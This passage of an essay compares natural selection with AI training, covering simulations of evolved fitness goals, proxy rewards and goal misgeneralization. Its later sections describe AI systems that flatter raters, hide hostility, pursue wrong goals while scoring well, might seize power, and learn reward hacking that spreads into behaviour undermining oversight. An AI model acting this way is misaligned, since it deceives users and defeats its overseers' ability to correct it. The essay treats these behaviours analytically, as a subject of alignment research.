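A reward that includes relatives' payoffs can also be hard to learn from. Suppose an agent's own payoff has a variance of 1 from round to round, and its reward also includes half the payoff of each of ten siblings, whose payoffs vary independently by the same amount. Each sibling adds 0.25 to the variance, raising the total from 1 to 3.5, so the agent needs 3.5 times as many rounds to learn the effect of its own acts equally well. It could avoid most of this added variance by counting only the effects it causes, as Hamilton's definition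 requires, but it would then have to know which effects those are.

### Agents that represent their own fitness

To show the path from base desires to a fitness goal, a simulation needs agents that can form some idea of their own fitness, so that selection can make them care about it. The agents in these simulations cannot. Ackley and Littman's agents learn which behavior brings reward, as do Kanagawa and Doya's. Batali and Grundy's planners predict the next state but not anything about offspring. The agents with rewards for relatives receive a number that depends on fitness, but they have no concept of fitness.

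Korb and Brumley's agents come closest, but they inherit their estimates of their chances of reproducing instead of working them out. The simulation also starts with the motive already in place, so it doesn't show how that motive could originate.

### A direct test

A direct test would need agents that live among relatives, can predict several years of their lives, and can get pleasure in ways that do not lead to offspring. Each agent would inherit weights for food, sex, comfort, contact with the young, and its own prediction of how a plan would affect its inclusive fitness. The weight for this prediction would start at zero, and mutations would be equally likely to raise or lower it.

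The experimenters would start with agents that predict poorly, then improve their predictions in stages by letting them plan further ahead and learn from each other's records. At some point, they would introduce a form of contraception, so that the desire for sex no longer led reliably to births. They would also run the same populations with parents chosen at random, so that the weights could change only through mutation and drift. This would show how much change to expect without selection.

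In separate runs, half of the population would have a fully developed fitness goal at the start and the other half would have the best proxy desires that had evolved so far. These runs would show whether a fitness goal wins once it exists, while the main runs would show whether selection can get there. Together they could distinguish between several of the explanations:

| Fitness goal starting from zero | Fitness goal given to half the population | Likely explanation |
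| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows and replaces the proxy desires | Wins | Continued selection can produce a fitness goal |
| Grows only among good predictors | Wins only among good predictors | Proxy desires make up for ignorance |
| Does not grow | Wins | A valley, or a lack of suitable mutations |
| Drifts | Neither side wins consistently | A plateau |
| Does not grow | Loses, even among good predictors | A fitness goal has a drawback of its own, such as the way others react to it |

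To study a plateau more closely, the experimenters could add a weight for some distant project, like the temple that takes 500 years. Selection might then strengthen either long-range goal, and the result might differ between runs. The experimenters could tell which goal had been strengthened by reading the inherited weights, which nobody can do with people. They should also check the agents' choices in unusual cases, such as whether an agent helps an identical twin's children as much as its own, because the agents' predictions might have become distorted, like those of Batali and Grundy's planners.

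The populations would have to be much larger than Kanagawa and Doya's. If half of a population has a fitness goal with a 1% advantage, that goal's share should rise to about 73% after 100 generations. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, chance alone would typically change the share by about 5 percentage points in a population of 10,000, but by about 35 points in a population of 140, where the goal's share could easily fall despite its advantage.

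Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Kanagawa and Doya's full runs took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion to the number of agents, 100 generations of 10,000 agents would take about nine days. Planning would add a lot of computing time, but experimenters could divide the work among many processors.

This version of the test gives agents a ready-made connection between an inherited weight and their idea of inclusive fitness, which genes may be unable to provide. A stricter version would remove that connection, so that genes could attach rewards only to sensory signals, or to fixed places in a network whose layout differed from one life to the next. Agents would have to form the idea of fitness themselves, and selection would have to make them care about it, perhaps through cues like those people use to recognize siblings. If a fitness goal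 evolved in the first version but not in the stricter one, the obstacle would be the genes' lack of access to the concept rather than any disadvantage of wanting fitness.

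## Whether the evolutionary argument carries over to training AI systems

The LessWrong post *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own optimization standards?* describes a path from replicators to planners with a fitness goal. It also raises the question of whether developers could give an AI system exactly the goal they had chosen if they trained it for long enough and took care that it did not get stuck with a slightly wrong goal partway. The post leaves this open. The answer depends on which obstacles to a fitness goal in natural selection also arise in AI training.

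### What training changes

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict human writing, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both stages use gradient descent, which estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score and then adjusts all the parameters together.

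*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two rewards in the second stage. The ground-truth reward, *r*(G), measures exactly what the developers intend, but they often cannot specify it. They use a proxy reward, *r*(P), instead, such as the output of a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. Training maximizes the average proxy reward,

E[*r*(P)]

in the hope that E[*r*(G)] will rise with it. Suppose that people rate flattering answers at 0.8 and honest ones at 0.6, but that the ground-truth values are −0.5 and 0.7. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 90%, the average proxy reward rises from 0.62 to 0.78, while the average ground-truth reward falls from 0.58 to −0.38.

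The main differences from selection are these:

| | Natural selection | Animal breeding | Training a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | Genes, which shape rewards and learning | Genes | Every parameter of the network |
| How often | Once a generation | Once a generation | After every batch of examples |
| What counts as success | Reproduction | Whatever the breeder picks | Accurate prediction or high reward |
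| Who can change the target or the environment | Nobody | The breeder | The developers |

The human genome also holds far less information than the parameters of a large language model. Its 3 billion letters would fill about 750 megabytes. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much.

### Evolution as a warning

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that developers will not get the goals they train for. One of the book's examples, which Soares gave on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is the mismatch between people's inherited taste for sugary, fatty food and modern junk food. The gap between what people pursued and what was good for them was small until new technology made it large.

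*A lot of people want kids*, from the book's online supplement, describes a hypothetical treatment that would replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules and prevent every disease. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many parents would be delighted with it. They also expect that an AI that cared about friendliness much as people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to fitness. For example, an AI that had learned to seek thanks might prefer a billion always-grateful simulated users over real people who sometimes complain.

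Others who find the comparison useful add that technology always changes the environment by adding options. Each new option is another chance to satisfy a proxy desire without producing the result that the desire used to produce. A system that could run its own factories would have far more options than a chat assistant. Developers would struggle to test how an AI behaves when it could really seize power, because a capable AI might not believe that the opportunity in the test was real.

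### Pope's reply

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this comparison confuses selection between lives with learning within them. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, after which selection changes the genes slightly. If a person starts to learn something that lowers fitness, selection does not correct it as it happens.

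AI developers adjust the learner itself and can correct it throughout training. According to Pope, to repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the training process, give it a reward that left out the developer's aims, let it do billions of times more learning than the outer process, and never supervise it. Pope therefore concludes that the gap between human values and fitness is a predictable effect of evolution's two levels, natural selection and learning within a lifetime, and provides no evidence about AI training.

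Pope also rejects the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one, because each brain learns from scratch. A hunter-gatherer and a modern office worker are the results of two separate training runs, and for someone who grows up around sweet shops, those shops are part of the training environment.

Pope's point is right about brains but not about base desires. Selection shaped the taste for sugar in one environment, and people inherit it in another. In AI, the closest counterpart is a reward function that developers designed for one kind of task and then reused for another. The warning therefore still applies, but to the reward function rather than the trained model. Some people also encounter new technology as adults. A woman who was thirty when the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960 had already formed many of her goals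 without it, so she is closer to a trained system that gets new options.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ a great deal, but they think the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement, they argue that our ancestors needed to look honest, and that a few genes could not hold a complete guide to lying, so making people who really cared about honesty was simpler. A network with billions of parameters can store a huge number of honest-sounding conversational patterns, so it needs an honest motive less. Learning to predict human writing does not supply that motive either, since a system can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

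This is a reasonable objection to the idea that AI will acquire human kindness the way humans did, but it also weakens the warning drawn from birth control. If evolution and training differ so much that the origins of friendship are no guide to training, then humans' failure to evolve a fitness goal may not be much of a guide either, and the argument has to rest on facts about gradient descent.

### Breeding for a trait

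The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape the training. He considers animal breeding a closer analogy. If people had been bred for friendliness and for accepting correction, he thinks they would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding program as abilities grew, he thinks the program might not break down until they were far beyond those of current humans.

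Dogs are the obvious example of selective breeding. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces, according to *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Dogs don't pursue inclusive fitness, but breeders weren't selecting for that, so it makes little sense to call this a failure. The post also acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might replace its owners with others who played with it more.

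The best answer to the breeding comparison is that breeders change only the traits they can detect and any traits that come with them. Breeders wanted the look of bulldogs and pugs and also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so hunting did not select against a color that people notice at once.

Suppose a breeder scores each animal's behavior, and the score is the sum of its real friendliness and its skill at hiding hostility. If the two traits vary independently and by the same amount, and are equally heritable, breeding from the top scorers raises both equally. When the average score has risen by 2 points, only 1 of those points is friendliness. The breeder could select for friendliness more effectively by watching the animals when they think they are alone.

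Dog breeders also start with a familiar animal whose traits vary in known ways, whereas a language model could differ from people in ways its developers have not thought to check. Neural networks do tend to learn simple patterns that fit their training data, so some goals are more likely than others, even among those that would pass the same tests. But the simplest pattern that fits may not be the one the developers intended.

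The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems will face a sudden change like the arrival of junk food. Christiano expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so that no system's goals have to survive a drastic change. This would remove much of the mismatch, though not for situations that developers cannot safely create during training.

### Behavior that hides a goal

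The farmer who wanted descendants and the neighbor who wanted heirs to build a temple were equally fit as long as they behaved alike. Likewise, two networks that give the same answers to every training example get the same score, so nothing in the score would lead gradient descent to turn one into the other.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that training a system to maximize reward does not in general make it want reward. Once a system is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to score well in training, since scoring well preserves its influence. A system could therefore reach a perfect score with the wrong goal, and more training of the same kind would not change that goal. The LessWrong poster hoped developers could avoid this situation by being careful.

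Unlike natural selection, developers can add training examples in which the true goal and a proxy goal lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies how to choose these examples. It defines a proxy goal as one that leads to nearly the same best behavior as the true goal in most training situations, but to radically different behavior in some new ones. Suppose the two goals lead to different behavior in one training situation in 1,000, and a system with the proxy goal gets a reward of 0 there and 1 everywhere else. Its average reward is 0.999, so ordinary training has little to correct.

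Minimax regret training instead trains the system on the situations where its expected regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, is greatest. In the example, the regret is 1 in the rare situation and 0 everywhere else, so the method would keep training on the rare one. The paper proves that an idealized version of this method is robust to the problem, whereas training on the average is not.

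Natural selection acts on average reproductive success, so if cuckoos visit one nest in 1,000, a songbird that feeds any chick in its nest does almost as well as one that wants its own young to survive. Unlike natural selection, developers can speed up selection for a goal by deliberately adding situations that reveal which goal an agent has, but they have to be able to construct those situations and score them correctly. A test for a goal that affects behavior only when an AI has real power over a country would be very hard to build.

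### Early proxies and rewarded cheating

A valley is probably less of an obstacle in training than in evolution. Selection depends on the right mutations arising, while gradient descent can change billions of parameters at once. Researchers have also connected the results of separate training runs by paths along which performance stays good, which suggests that these results aren't isolated peaks.

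Training can still have plateaus, however, because a tendency that a model picks up early, such as agreeing with whoever is talking to it, will persist wherever it does not reduce the reward. Like selection, training by reward also needs variants to work on, because it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives. If the model admits a certain kind of mistake once in a million answers, a sample of 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including an admission to reward. The developers could write some admissions themselves and train the model on those, whereas a population has to wait for a mutation.

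Experiments on language models give more direct evidence about what models learn from reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to behave badly in ways the training had never rewarded, and some of this behavior would have undermined human oversight.

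The researchers next trained the model to behave well in ordinary chats. It then behaved well in tests that resembled those chats, but still behaved badly when it worked through longer tasks by itself. This result is consistent with a plateau, because the second round of training corrected the model's behavior in the situations it covered and left problems elsewhere.

In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider bad behavior largely went away. The reward reinforced the same kind of act both times, so it alone cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while cheating with permission teaches it only a way of doing the task.

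Nothing in natural selection corresponds to that instruction. A gene for feeding cuckoos has the same effect on fitness regardless of what the bird is told. Human learning isn't a close match either. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes, about similar results, that people's values seldom change so widely after a few recent rewards. The experiment supports the general claim that the goal behind a rewarded act can differ from the one the trainer intended. But it measured behavior, so the model's goals could only be inferred, and the researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat.

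### Targets that the learner or the trainer cannot observe

No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive fitness, and genes had no reliable way to connect a desire to it. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty and human welfare from text, often before any training by reward, and gradient descent can adjust any connection inside the network. So one of the two routes by which an objective can become an agent's goal, a pointer to something the agent already understands, looks much easier in training than in evolution.

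A system can understand a concept without having it as a goal. People have known what a grandchild is for as long as they have had language, yet selection did not make the number of grandchildren their overriding aim. Either genes could not make that desire strong enough, or planning for grandchildren did not increase fitness. Training may avoid the first problem, but a version of the second arises whenever a model can get more reward by doing something other than pursuing what its developers intended.

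Training can also reward the wrong behavior, because it responds only to what the graders or the reward function record. Natural selection doesn't have this problem, since the genes that leave more copies are the ones that spread. If people approve of an answer that harms them, training makes such answers more common. Some chat models have encouraged users' delusions, and *selective breeding as a better analogy* attributes this to the training objective itself, which rewards models for being enjoyable to talk to.

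So even if long training could give a system exactly the goal its reward function specifies, that might not be the goal its developers wanted. Sotala's fixed target, correct classification, is easier in this respect because people can usually check what is in a picture, whereas it is much harder to check whether advice will be good for someone in ten years. Christiano doubts that people could build any reward function that they would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent system to optimize as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about training in which the reward function becomes smarter along with the system it evaluates.
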